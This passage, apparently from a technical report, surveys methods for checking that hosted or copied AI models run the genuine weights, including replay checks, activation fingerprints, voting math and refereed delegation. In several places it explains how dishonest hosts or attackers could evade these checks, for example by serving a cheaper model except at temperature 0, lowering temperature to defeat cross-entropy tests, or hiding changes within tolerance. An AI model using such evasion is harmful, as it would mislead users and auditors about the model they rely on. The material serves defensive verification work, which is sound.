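A host has to cooperate by accepting a seed and disclosing how it draws tokens, except at temperature 0, where the team can check whether the host chose the most likely token each time. In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues used this temperature-0 check on five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's scores fell between those of the original model and a version with an 8-bit cache. SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra scored higher, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation template, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score therefore means that a host is running something different from the team's reference, but it does not necessarily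 mean the model is worse.

A dishonest host can also serve the genuine model at temperature 0 and a cheaper one at every other setting. The only protection is to check requests like those that users send.

### Comparing activations

When two servers choose the same token, Token-DiFR does not measure how close they came to choosing different ones. Activations (the intermediate results of the calculation) do show this, because slightly wrong weights change them at every token. A host willing to record activations can therefore prove more with fewer output tokens.

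Sending every activation would take too much bandwidth, since a modern model has 4,096 or more per token in a single layer. In Activation-DiFR, another method from Karvonen and colleagues, the host and the team use a shared seed to generate the same few lists of random weights, for example eight. For each list, both multiply every activation by its weight and add up the products. The eight sums form a fingerprint of the token. The team measures the distance between the two fingerprints by subtracting its sums from the host's, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. These random sums roughly preserve relative distances, so if two sets of activations are far apart, their fingerprints usually are too.

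For each fault in the Qwen model, the table shows the smallest sample size tested that was large enough to detect the fault almost perfectly while rejecting no more than 1% of sound samples.

| Fault | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights at 4 bits | 1,000 tokens | 4 tokens |
| Cache at 8 bits | 10,000 tokens | 16 tokens |
| Wrong seed | 100 tokens | Not detected |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Not detected with 10,000 | Not detected |

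TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues proposed earlier in 2025, also compares activations. The host records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last layer and encodes them as a polynomial to save space. The team runs the same text through its own copy, finds the same activations and compares their values. With its original limit, the same for every model, TOPLOC misses small changes such as quantization. With a limit fitted to the model, it detects 4-bit weights from a few tokens, as Activation-DiFR does, but needs more data per token. When an A100 server ran the Qwen model and the trusted copy ran on an H200, TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token to reliably detect an 8-bit cache, while Activation-DiFR needed 7.25. Activation-DiFR's developers reported these results, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

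Neither method checks where the text came from. A host could write any text, run the genuine model over it once and send perfect fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues reply that a host that wants to save money gains nothing this way, because it still has to run the genuine model. That seems too strong, since they also note that reading a finished text is three to five times as fast as writing one. A host could therefore write the text with a cheaper model and still save some computation. An attacker who wants to change the answers isn't trying to save money anyway. For detecting tampering, as opposed to cost-cutting, activations are useful only together with a check on the tokens.

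With all replay methods, the team has to run the model itself. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid this by letting a host prove that it did the calculation correctly, but they are far too slow. One system took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and at that rate a 2,000-token answer would take over 18 days.

Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, propose a faster compromise. The host publishes a short tag that commits it to all its activations. The team then picks some layers, and the host must prove that its activations there match the tag. For Meta's LLaMA2, this added 0.97% to the time the host needed to produce an answer. The team's part took 0.12% of that time and didn't use a GPU. The cryptography guarantees only that the host can't change its activations after committing to them. The team can establish only with some probability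 that they came from the right calculation, and that probability depends on which layers it checks.

### When the team can see only text

Many hosts return only text, without a seed, so the team can't tell which token the server should have chosen. It can only check whether the server's answers look like samples from the right model.

If the team has the weights, it can replay the answers through the trusted copy and measure their cross-entropy, which is how unlikely the tokens are on average under that copy. A model with 4-bit weights tends to choose tokens that are slightly less likely under the original. This check can need five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR, and it is easy to evade. Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a 4-bit Llama model to 0.89, which made it choose high-probability tokens more often and brought its average cross-entropy back to normal. Cross-entropy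 then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the change.

**Model equality testing**, a method by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, needs only samples from a trusted copy, not the weights. The team gives both machines the same prompts many times and measures the similarity of any two answers by the share of positions where they have the same character. Suppose the average similarity is 0.40 between two of the server's answers, 0.42 between two of the copy's, and 0.35 between one of each. The test statistic is 0.40 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.12. If both machines ran the same model, it would be close to 0. To check whether 0.12 could be due to chance, the team can shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and see how often the statistic is at least as large. Gao and colleagues used this test in the audit of Llama endpoints that *One Token Is Enough* cites.

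**The rank-based uniformity test**, by Zhu and colleagues, compares one answer per prompt from the server with typically 100 from the trusted copy. The team ranks all 101 by their probability under the trusted copy. If the server runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank. Over 100 prompts, about ten of the server's answers should be among the least likely tenth, and 30 would be suspicious. The team needs probabilities from its own copy but only text from the server. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the test can't reliably distinguish an 8-bit model from the original.

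**Single-token fingerprints** cost the least to run. When asked for a random answer, language models favour certain answers, and the favourites differ from model to model. Asked repeatedly for a random number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly 53, while Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. *One Token Is Enough* bases a test on this, using 40 prompts: ten such questions (a colour, an animal, a coin flip) in each of four languages. The team asks each prompt about 15 times and compares the frequencies of the answers with those from a trusted copy, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no answers in common).

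In a survey of 165 models, the median distance was 0.140 between two samples from the same model and 0.463 between samples from different models. When the distance limit is set so that mistaking one model for two is as common as mistaking two models for one, each error rate is 7.3% with all 40 prompts and 10.6% with eight prompts, or about 120 one-word answers. Collecting data on a model cost 21 cents on average.

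The median distance between copies of the same model on two hosts was 0.227, so some of the difference comes from the hosts. Ten of the 34 such pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Some of those hosts may be running the wrong model, but updated weights or openly declared quantization could also explain the result.

All the impostors in the survey were different models, so these error rates don't apply to a 4-bit version or a slightly altered copy of the right one. A backdoor that doesn't affect ordinary answers would probably not change the number a model gives most often. The test is more useful for discovering hidden relationships between models. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, had a distance of 0.141 from an open-weight Qwen model, about the same as the distance between two samples from one model. A team that lists the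 base model of each copy to look for common causes could use this test to check what suppliers say about those base models.

These text tests detect a change only if it shifts the overall statistics of the answers to the prompts sent. They don't examine individual answers, and they miss a change that appears only in response to a trigger absent from those prompts.

### Good weights, bad answers

Moonshot's trouble with other companies' hosting of its open models began with tool calls, which are requests the model writes in a fixed format to make a program do something, such as search the web. For its Kimi K2 model, Moonshot released *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which sends a host a fixed set of prompts and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. According to EvalScope's *K2 Verifier*, the test checks whether the host's model calls a tool on the same prompts as the original and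 whether the calls follow the required format. It doesn't compare the wording of the outputs.

The measure of similarity is F1, which is lowered by both missing and unwanted calls. Suppose Moonshot's service calls a tool on 1,000 prompts and the host does so on 900, with 700 prompts in common. F1 is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two totals, so here it is 1,400 / 1,900, or 74%. Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts reached only 61 to 72%.

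One host's software caused problems without any sign of tampering or cost-cutting. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM out of the box. Moonshot's own service had made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 requests with no format errors, but the engineer's first results were "broken". The engineer had recorded the exact release of the weights, so checking their hash would not have revealed the problem.

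Even services that work correctly can differ. On the same test, Moonshot's own service made 1,286 calls and a faster version of it made 1,301. Before the team judges a host's similarity score, it should run the original twice and measure how similar the two runs are. Kimi also includes a test with long mathematical answers, because faults in the cache and damage from quantization can go unnoticed in short ones.

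Developers can make such mistakes on their own servers as well. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025, all of them in the serving system:

- From 5 August, the system sent some short requests to servers configured for very long ones. This affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour.
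- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Some users who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answers.
- Code released around the same time exposed a fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes dropped the most probable token altogether, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

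The stray characters and the dropped token had different causes, although Karvonen and colleagues describe them as one bug. The dropped token was especially hard to find because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault came and went depending on whether engineers had debugging tools on. Anthropic's usual benchmarks missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still gets the final answer right.

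A token-by-token check doesn't depend on the final answer. If a server replaces a token that was much more likely than the others, the replacement gets a high score. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a similar fault, in which the server ignored the model's probabilities for 1% of tokens and picked at random between the two most likely. For the Llama model, they could detect the fault fairly quickly from the average score. For the Qwen model, they couldn't distinguish it from ordinary noise until they counted only the most extreme scores, and then 10,000 tokens were enough. Only Anthropic or another company that holds Claude's weights could run such a check on Claude, because replay requires them.

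A check can detect a faulty server only if at least one of its requests reaches that server. When the routing bug affected 0.8% of requests, as it did initially, a tester would have needed 373 independent requests for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. Requests in one conversation were not independent, because Anthropic's system tended to keep sending a user to the same server. The team should therefore open a new session for each test. It should also continue testing after the server goes into use, because both of the later bugs arrived with routine updates.

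## How approximate agreement changes the number of copies

Agreement within a tolerance is not transitive, which means two results can each match a third without matching each other. Suppose the tolerance is 0.10 and three servers assign probabilities of 0.40, 0.48 and 0.56 to the same token. The first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first and third don't match because they are 0.16 apart. This can't happen when comparing file hashes, because they must be identical to match.

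The groups of copies that agree therefore overlap, so the team can't sort its copies into separate groups and trust the largest. Whether a server passes can also depend on which copy the team compares it with. Checks over time have the same weakness. If the team compares a server's answers each month with those from the month before, every change may be within 0.10 while the total after five months reaches 0.50, so each check should use the same saved reference.

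A corrupted component can hide any change smaller than the tolerance, and sometimes a larger one. Suppose the right probability is 0.48 and sound servers stay within 0.05 of it. One sound server can report 0.43 and another 0.53, so a tolerance below 0.10 would sometimes reject a sound component. But with a tolerance of 0.10, a corrupted component that reports 0.63 matches the sound copy at 0.53. Its error is 0.15, three times the largest error of a sound server. If the team has three copies and requires two to agree (k = 2), the votes of that sound copy and one compromised copy are enough to pass it.

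Counting mismatched tokens has a similar weakness. Suppose a team rejects a server at 25 mismatches in 770 tokens and expects about 15 from a sound server. An attacker could change nine more tokens, chosen to reverse the conclusions of several answers, and still expect to stay below the limit.

### Votes that are sometimes wrong

With exact agreement and one compromised copy (f = 1), a check that uses three copies and a threshold of two never passes a corrupted component or blocks a sound one. Now suppose each honest copy agrees with a sound component 90% of the time and with a corrupted one 5% of the time, independently of the others. In the worst case, the compromised copy always votes for a corrupted component and against a sound one.

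With three copies, a corrupted component starts with one vote and needs only one more from the two honest copies. Both reject it with probability 0.95² = 0.9025, so it is wrongly accepted 9.75% of the time. A sound component needs both honest votes, which it gets with probability 0.9² = 81%.

In general, a corrupted component passes if at least k − 1 of the n − 1 honest copies agree with it, and a sound one passes if at least k of them do. The table uses a majority threshold in the first three rows and keeps k at f + 1 in the last two.

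| Copies | Threshold k | False acceptance | Correct acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 9.8% | 81% |
| 5 | 3 | 1.4% | 94.8% |
| 7 | 4 | 0.22% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 2 | 18.5% | 99.6% |
| 7 | 2 | 26.5% | 99.99% |

For hashes, f + 1 is a safe threshold however many copies the team has, because no honest copy reports a false hash. With a tolerance, each extra honest copy adds another chance of a mistaken vote, so the threshold has to rise with the number of copies. If the threshold k stays at 2, going from three copies to seven raises false acceptance from 9.8% to 26.5%.

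To keep both error rates below 1%, the team needs eight copies and k = 4, which gives 0.38% false acceptance and 0.27% false rejection. Exact agreement needed only three copies. Using the minimum of 2f + 1 copies also gives worse results as f grows. With five copies, two of them compromised, and k = 3, false acceptance is 14.3% and correct acceptance is 72.9%.

These results fit He and Yu's formula for honest voters that make mistakes, 2f + e + u + 1. Seven copies with k = 4 can tolerate one compromised copy, two honest copies that wrongly approve (e = 2) and two that wrongly refuse (u = 2). Each error rate in the table is the chance that more than two honest copies make the corresponding mistake.

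The 5% figure holds only for a corruption of a certain size, which the attacker chooses. If a subtler change gets past each honest copy half the time, false acceptance with majority thresholds is 75% for three copies, 69% for five and 66% for seven. Extra copies add almost no protection against a change that an individual comparison can barely detect. The figures also assume that the copies make errors independently, which may not be true if they run the same serving software.

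### More copies or more test inputs?

The team can also make each comparison more reliable by using more test inputs. Suppose each copy averages a mismatch score over its inputs and agrees if the average is below a limit. If the averages follow a normal distribution with the same spread for sound and corrupted components, agreement rates of 90% for sound components and 5% for corrupted ones put the limit 1.28 standard deviations above the sound components' mean and 1.64 below the corrupted components' mean. Doubling the number of inputs divides the standard deviation by √2, so these distances grow to 1.81 and 2.33 standard deviations. An honest copy then agrees with a sound component 96.5% of the time and with a corrupted one 1.0% of the time.

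| Copies | Inputs per copy | False acceptance | Correct acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Original number | 9.8% | 81% |
| 3 | Twice as many | 2.0% | 93.1% |
| 3 | Four times as many | 0.10% | 99.0% |
| 5 | Original number | 1.4% | 94.8% |
| 5 | Twice as many | 0.06% | 99.3% |
| 7 | Original number | 0.22% | 98.4% |

For a given amount of computation, adding copies is slightly better than adding inputs. Five copies run on the original inputs use less computation than three copies run on twice as many, and they make fewer errors of both kinds. But the team should normally add inputs first, because it can replay another thousand tokens in minutes, while finding two more holders who don't share a cause of failure with the existing ones may take weeks.

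More inputs only remove the errors caused by too small a sample. If a sound copy gives different results because it runs other software, a larger sample measures that difference more precisely, and the copy may then reject a sound component every time. Adding copies doesn't help if all of them use the same prompts and the fault doesn't show on those prompts, because they will all wrongly agree. Giving each copy its own prompts covers more inputs and makes the errors more independent.

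### Why the median is safe

Sometimes the team needs a reference value rather than just votes, for example the probability that a sound model gives to a particular token. Suppose it has five copies, two of them compromised. The honest copies report 0.41, 0.42 and 0.44, and the compromised ones report 0.90 and 0.95. The mean is 0.62, which is far from any honest report, but the median is 0.44, which is one of the honest reports.

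The median of 2f + 1 reports always lies within the range of the honest ones. If it were higher than every honest report, then it and the f reports above it would all have to come from compromised copies, one more than the f the team assumed. The same argument rules out a median below the honest range. Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1986), prove more generally that, given more than 2f reports, discarding the f lowest and the f highest leaves only values within the honest range.

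A compromised copy can still move the median within the range of the honest reports. With three copies, it can push the median to whichever honest report is closer to the corrupted component's value. Comparing the component with the median is therefore no stricter than a vote with k = 2.

The team also has to set a deadline, because it can no longer wait for f + 1 identical reports as it could with hashes. Without a deadline, it can count on only n − f reports, and f of those may be false. To find a safe median, it needs n − f ≥ 2f + 1, or at least 3f + 1 copies, which is four instead of three when f = 1. With a deadline, a missing report is evidence of a fault, so 2f + 1 copies are enough. For example, if f = 1 and one of three copies misses the deadline, the other two must both be honest.

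If the team can't set a deadline and has only 2f + 1 copies, it can wait for f + 1 reports that are all within the tolerance of each other. At least one comes from an honest copy, so all of them are within the tolerance of an honest report. The result may lie slightly outside the honest range.

### Several parties with slightly different numbers

Three honest offices, A, B and C, measure the same quantity and get 0.40, 0.44 and 0.48. A fourth office, D, is compromised. The honest offices want to end up with nearly the same number even if D sends each of them a different one. Dolev and colleagues call this approximate agreement, and require that the honest participants' final values be within a chosen distance ε of each other and that each lie within the range of the honest starting values.

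In each round, every office sends its value to all the others, discards the f lowest and the f highest of the four values it now has, and averages what is left. (If f is 2 or more, the algorithm averages only the lowest remaining value and every f-th one after it.) Suppose D reports 0 to A, 0.44 to B and 1 to C:

| Office | Values it has | After discarding one at each end | New value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
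| A | 0, 0.40, 0.44, 0.48 | 0.40, 0.44 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.40, 0.44, 0.44, 0.48 | 0.44, 0.44 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.40, 0.44, 0.48, 1 | 0.44, 0.48 | 0.46 |

The honest offices' values were 0.08 apart and are now 0.04 apart. Dolev and colleagues prove that each round at least halves this distance whatever D does, so it is below 0.001 after seven rounds. With seven participants, one of them compromised, each round cuts the distance to a fifth or less of what it was.

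Without signatures, approximate agreement needs at least 3f + 1 participants to tolerate f compromised ones, the same number as exact agreement. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ghinea and Liu-Zhang, gives 2f + 1 as the minimum with signatures when messages arrive on time. Signatures can't help if half the participants may be compromised. For example, if two offices start at 0.4 and two at 0.6, each pair has to allow for the other pair being compromised, so neither can move toward the other.

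In the original method, the participants calculate the number of rounds from the spread of the first reports. Ghinea and Liu-Zhang point out that this lets compromised participants decide how long the process takes. If D first reports one million and ε is 0.001, the offices calculate that they need 30 rounds. For probabilities, the offices can avoid this by fixing the number of rounds in advance, since values between 0 and 1 need at most ten.

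Approximate agreement is possible on some networks where exact agreement is not. If messages can take arbitrarily long, no method that is guaranteed to finish can produce exact agreement, even with one faulty participant. Dolev and colleagues gave a method for reaching approximate agreement on such networks with 5f + 1 participants, where f is the number that may be faulty. Later researchers reduced this to 3f + 1, which Ghinea and Liu-Zhang list as the best possible.

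Nearly equal numbers can still lead to opposite decisions. If the offices reject any component that scores above 0.1, an office with a score of 0.0999 will install it and an office with 0.1001 won't. If the offices must all make the same choice, they should relay each other's reports, as they did with their votes, until every honest office has the same list. They can then take the median of that list and get exactly the same number. Dolev and colleagues mention this method too. It also needs 3f + 1 participants, as well as a network with deadlines.

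### Long lists of numbers

A model's output is usually more than one number, since it includes a probability for every possible next token. An obvious way to combine several reports is to take the median for each token separately, but this can produce an answer that no honest copy would accept. Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, give an example in which three honest participants report these probabilities:

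| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First report | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Second report | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Third report | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Median of each column | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Each median is within the range of the honest values for its token, but the three medians add up to only 0.5, so they are not a valid set of probabilities. This happens even when no participant is compromised.

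Vaidya and Garg therefore require the answer to lie in the convex hull of the honest reports, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For two points this is the line segment between them, and for three it is a triangle. Any weighted average of valid probabilities is also valid. Mendes and Herlihy studied the same problem for networks with no deadline for message delivery in *Multidimensional approximate agreement in Byzantine asynchronous systems* (2013).

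The stricter condition requires more participants. Suppose each report consists of two numbers, which makes it a point on a plane, and the team receives (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). One report may be false, but the team doesn't know which. If the first is false, the answer must lie on the line segment between the other two, and the same reasoning applies if the second or third is false. To cover every case, the answer would have to lie on all three sides of a triangle. No point does, so three reports are not enough.

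A fourth report solves the problem. Among four points on a plane, either one lies within the triangle formed by the others, or two line segments joining separate pairs of points cross. The team can safely use the inner point in the first case and the crossing point in the second, because whichever report it leaves out, that point stays within the triangle formed by the other three.

For reports of d numbers, a single team needs at least (d + 1)f + 1 of them. If d = 1 this is 2f + 1, the number needed for a safe median. Participants who have to reach the same answer among themselves need at least 3f + 1 as well, or (d + 2)f + 1 if there are no deadlines and they settle for approximate agreement. With f = 1, this is what a single team would need:

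| What the copies report | d | Copies needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One score | 1 | 3 |
| A fingerprint of eight sums | 8 | 10 |
| Probabilities for 100,000 tokens | 99,999 | 100,001 |
| 27 billion weights | 27 billion | 27,000,000,002 |

(For the probabilities, d is one less than the number of tokens because the last probability follows from the others.)

Storing that many copies of the team's 54-gigabyte model would take about 1.5 billion terabytes. Both of the original solutions for networks without deadlines also require exponential computation, as Dotan, Stern and Zohar (2022) note in *Validated Byzantine Asynchronous Multidimensional Approximate Agreement*.

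*Improved Solutions for Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Centroid Computation* (2023) proposes the weaker condition that the answer lie within a box around the honest reports, which means each number must fall within the range of the honest values for that number. A team that receives every report directly can meet this condition with 2f + 1 copies by taking the median of each number separately.

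For weights, however, the box gives an attacker a lot of freedom. With two honest copies and one compromised copy, the attacker can set the median of each weight to any value between the two honest ones. If the honest copies differ in all 27 billion weights, the attacker gets 27 billion such choices. The attacker has no choice only when the honest copies are identical, and in that case comparing hashes would have been enough.

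Even an average of honest weights may not work as a model. The two-neuron network from the discussion of reordering multiplies its input by 2 × 3 + 5 × 7 = 41. Averaging its weights with those of the reordered version gives incoming weights of 3.5 and 3.5 and outgoing weights of 5 and 5, so the averaged network multiplies its input by 35 instead of 41.

The team should therefore ask each copy for one number at a time, such as an average score from replaying the component's answers. The median of 2f + 1 scores is then safe, however many weights went into calculating them.

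### Comparing outputs by meaning

*Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* argues that engineers should not treat every difference between redundant runs as a fault in tasks where correct results can vary, such as detecting objects in camera images. Two runs may draw slightly different boxes around the same car, and both may be right. The paper proposes comparing what the results mean and changing the input a little for each run, so that the runs can expose some of the model's mistakes as well as hardware faults.

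*GPU Implementation of Semantic Diverse DMR and TMR for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024) describes a tool based on this idea. The tool runs the detector YOLOv4 on, for example, the original image, a mirror image and a version shifted by five pixels. It converts the results back to the original coordinates and combines them by voting, averaging or taking the maximum. It also merges cars, buses, motorbikes and trucks into one class, "vehicle", so a run that finds a truck agrees with one that finds a car. But all the runs use the same weights, so altered weights would affect them all.

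To decide whether two boxes show the same object, engineers usually divide the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, require a minimum score of 0.5. Two boxes of equal height, each 100 pixels wide, score 0.67 if one is shifted 20 pixels sideways and 0.43 if it is shifted 40. Three such boxes at 0, 20 and 40 pixels are another case of non-transitive agreement, because the middle one matches both of the others but they don't match each other. The minimum allows a sideways shift of up to a third of the box's width, so a corrupted detector could place a 1.8-metre-wide car 60 centimetres to one side and still agree with a sound detector.

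Nagao and Machida tested up to five different detectors on images from a driving simulator. In the table, "at least one right" and "all right" are average shares of the detections in an image. The last three columns give mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality from 0 to 1, when the system keeps objects found by any detector, at least half of the detectors, or all of them.

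| Detectors | At least one right | All right | Any | At least half | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 81% | 81% | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 90% | 73% | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.521 |
| 3 | 93% | 70% | 0.584 | 0.560 | 0.481 |
| 4 | 95% | 67% | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.493 |
| 5 | 96% | 63% | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.410 |

Adding detectors makes it more likely that at least one is right but less likely that all are. The voting rule determines how much the system can benefit from the higher chance that at least one is right. The best result came from four detectors, two of which had to agree, but it was only slightly better than that of the best single detector, RetinaNet, which scored 0.588. Adding a fifth detector lowered the score, partly because "at least half" now meant three detectors instead of two, and perhaps partly because the fifth was the weakest.

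Nagao and Machida also gave one detector the views of five cameras mounted side by side. Keeping only the objects found in at least half of the views reduced the score from 0.522 with one camera to 0.374 with five. They judged every result against the central camera's view, and objects appear in slightly different places in the other views. A comparison by meaning has to correct for such differences first, as the tool does when it reverses the mirroring.

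A vote between two detectors can reveal a disagreement but not settle it. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, a 2020 study of paired neural networks, a vote returns either "Positive" or "Undecided".

### When a one-sided difference is acceptable

A tolerance treats errors in both directions alike, but often one direction matters more. A medical model that slightly overestimates the risk of a serious disease leads to extra tests, while one that underestimates it leads to missed cases. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, define four grades of trustworthiness that allow for this difference. They compare an already trusted model with a "copy", which is a model with a different learning algorithm or different training data. The comparison uses the probabilities that the two models give to each possible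 answer for a given input.

- A copy is **justifiably trustworthy** if it gives every answer the same probability as the original.
- It is **equally trustworthy** if this holds for the answers that matter.
- It is **weakly trustworthy** if it gives each answer that matters at least as high a probability as the original does, and both models consider the same answers possible.
- It is **almost trustworthy** if it meets the condition on probabilities, even if the two models consider different answers possible.

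Ceragioli and Primiero use the example of a model that estimates the severity of a patient's hepatitis. The table adds invented numbers to their example. Only moderate, major and extreme cases matter, and each copy has the highest grade it qualifies for.

| | Absent | Minor | Moderate | Major | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 50% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Equally trustworthy copy | 55% | 15% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
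| Weakly trustworthy copy | 45% | 15% | 20% | 13% | 7% |
| Almost trustworthy copy | 50% | 0% | 30% | 13% | 7% |

Unlike agreement within a tolerance, all four grades are transitive. If one copy never gives a severe case a lower probability than the original does, and a second copy never gives it a lower probability than the first does, then the second never gives it a lower probability than the original. The weak and almost grades are not symmetric, however, because the original is not a trustworthy copy of a model that overestimates this probability.

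Transitivity doesn't keep the models close together. Ceragioli and Primiero prove that two endless chains of almost trustworthy copies can start from identical systems and never match again. Even a single copy can differ widely from the original. If the original gives a patient a 5% chance of an extreme case, a copy that gives the same patient a 15% chance of a moderate case, 10% of a major one and 75% of an extreme one still counts as almost trustworthy. An attacker's model could therefore flood a hospital with false alarms and still pass this test.

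A team that uses these grades should therefore consider the attacker's possible aims when choosing which answers matter, and should also set an upper limit if overestimates could do harm. It will also need some tolerance for numerical noise, which means that even these grades are no longer transitive, since a series of small shortfalls can add up to a large one.

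## Finding which copy is wrong when two disagree

Suppose the team sends a prompt to its new server and to the laboratory's copy and gets two different answers, although both operators say they did exactly the same calculation. A vote between two copies ends in a tie, so it can't identify the wrong one. Repeating the whole calculation could, but the team may have no other machine that can run the model. A laptop can be enough, because two calculations that start from the same numbers and end with different ones must first differ at a particular step, and the laptop can repeat that step to check which copy got it wrong.

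Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, turned this idea into a procedure called refereed delegation. A client gives the same job to several servers and gets the right answer as long as at least one of them is honest. If two servers disagree, a referee with little computing power, who can be the client, finds the step where they part:

1. Both servers divide the job into the same steps. The state after a step is every number that later steps will need.
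2. The referee asks both servers for a hash of their state halfway through. If the hashes match, it searches the second half, and otherwise the first.
3. It keeps halving until one step remains. The servers agree on the state before this step and disagree on the state after it.
4. The referee gets the earlier state from either server, checks it against the agreed hash, repeats the step, and rejects any server that reported a different result.

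An honest server can't lose, because its state after every step is the one the referee would calculate. A dishonest server can report a false hash for any step, but it starts from the agreed state and ends with a false answer. It therefore has to go from a true state to a false one at some step, and reporting more false hashes only changes where the referee catches it.

For a job of a million steps, halving takes 20 rounds. The servers can shorten this by sending 100 evenly spaced hashes per round:

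| Round | Steps between hashes | Last match after step | First mismatch after step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,000 | 370,000 | 380,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 374,200 | 374,300 |
| 3 | 1 | 374,251 | 374,252 |

The referee repeats step 374,252. Each server has sent 300 hashes, which total less than 10 kilobytes. A dispute over a hundred million steps would take only one more round.

*Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), a later account of the method, describes a prototype for Windows programs and tests it on live cloud servers. Blockchain developers then adopted the idea. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues explain in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) that the Ethereum systems Arbitrum and Optimism accept results by default and run such a dispute only if someone challenges a result.

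### One honest party instead of a majority

To tolerate f compromised copies, a vote needs 2f + 1 copies in total, but with a referee f + 1 are enough. The team groups the copies by answer, and the referee settles disputes between two groups at a time, eliminating the loser. The right answer never loses, so it is the only one left after the last dispute. If four copies are compromised, the team can get the right answer with five copies in total, whereas a vote would need nine.

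The guarantee no longer holds if every copy is compromised. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verde*, a version of refereed delegation for machine learning, that the referee would then expose all the copies but one and accept the remaining copy's false answer, with no evidence against it. If all the copies give the same false answer, no dispute begins.

Suppose, as before, that each copy has an independent 10% chance of being compromised. A vote among three copies has a compromised majority 2.8% of the time. With a referee, the team is in danger only if all three are compromised, which happens 0.1% of the time. Even two copies and a referee are safer than a vote among three, with a risk of 1%. The advantage shrinks if the copies can fail together. With a 2% chance of an event that corrupts them all, the risk for three copies is 4.7% with a vote and 2.1% with a referee.

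Who settles the dispute also matters. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system in which one honest verifier is enough to detect a false result, but a committee then repeats the whole calculation and votes, so the final decision still depends on a majority. A referee that repeats the disputed step can decide alone, but it must set deadlines, because a dishonest server could otherwise stall forever. An honest server that loses its connection may then miss a deadline and lose the dispute.

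The two parties must also agree on where the calculation starts. Anchuri and colleagues prove that the right claim about a neural network's output always wins if one of two parties is honest, but they assume that someone has honestly published a commitment, similar to a hash, to the weights. So a referee can establish whether the new server ran a particular file correctly, but the team still needs the file check to establish whether the file is sound. If two holders report different hashes for the file, a referee can help only if both say they produced it by the same repeatable training run.

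### Verde: from a training run to one operator

Suppose a client pays two trainers to do the same training run of a million steps, and they return different weights. Verde first searches for the step where the two runs diverge. Even a single step of a large model is too much work for a laptop, so Verde continues the search inside that step until the referee has to repeat only one operator, such as a matrix multiplication.

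**Phase 1 finds the training step.** The state here is the weights plus the optimizer state, which is what the training algorithm stores about each weight from earlier steps. Arun and colleagues report that hashing this state on an Apple M3 processor takes about 2.5 seconds for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 15 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter one. For the larger model, hashing after every step would take 174 days.

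The trainers avoid this by saving only 100 checkpoints during the run, which takes 25 minutes of hashing. If they disagree, they return to the last checkpoint they agree on and rerun the next 10,000 steps, saving 100 new checkpoints. Then they do the same for the 100 steps after the last new checkpoint they agree on. Altogether they repeat about 1% of the training.

Storage is the larger burden. One set of 8 billion weights at 32 bits takes 32 gigabytes, so 100 sets take 3.2 terabytes. With 20 checkpoints per round, the weights need only 640 gigabytes, but the trainers have to repeat more than 5% of the run. To resume training, they also need the optimizer state, which is twice the size of the weights, so both storage figures triple.

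**Phase 2 finds the operator.** The trainers repeat the disputed step and make a record of every operator in it. The record contains the operation, its connections to other operators, and hashes of the numbers that go in and come out. Each trainer sends the referee the hashes of its records. The referee checks that they combine into the checkpoint hash from Phase 1, so that neither trainer can change its account, and asks for the first record on which they differ. What happens next depends on the difference:

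- If the operation or its connections differ, the referee consults the client's description of the model.
- If an input differs, the referee looks at where it came from. For a weight from the starting checkpoint, each trainer must show that its hash belongs to the agreed Merkle tree, which only the honest one can do. For the output of an earlier operator, the referee looks in that operator's record, on which both trainers agree.
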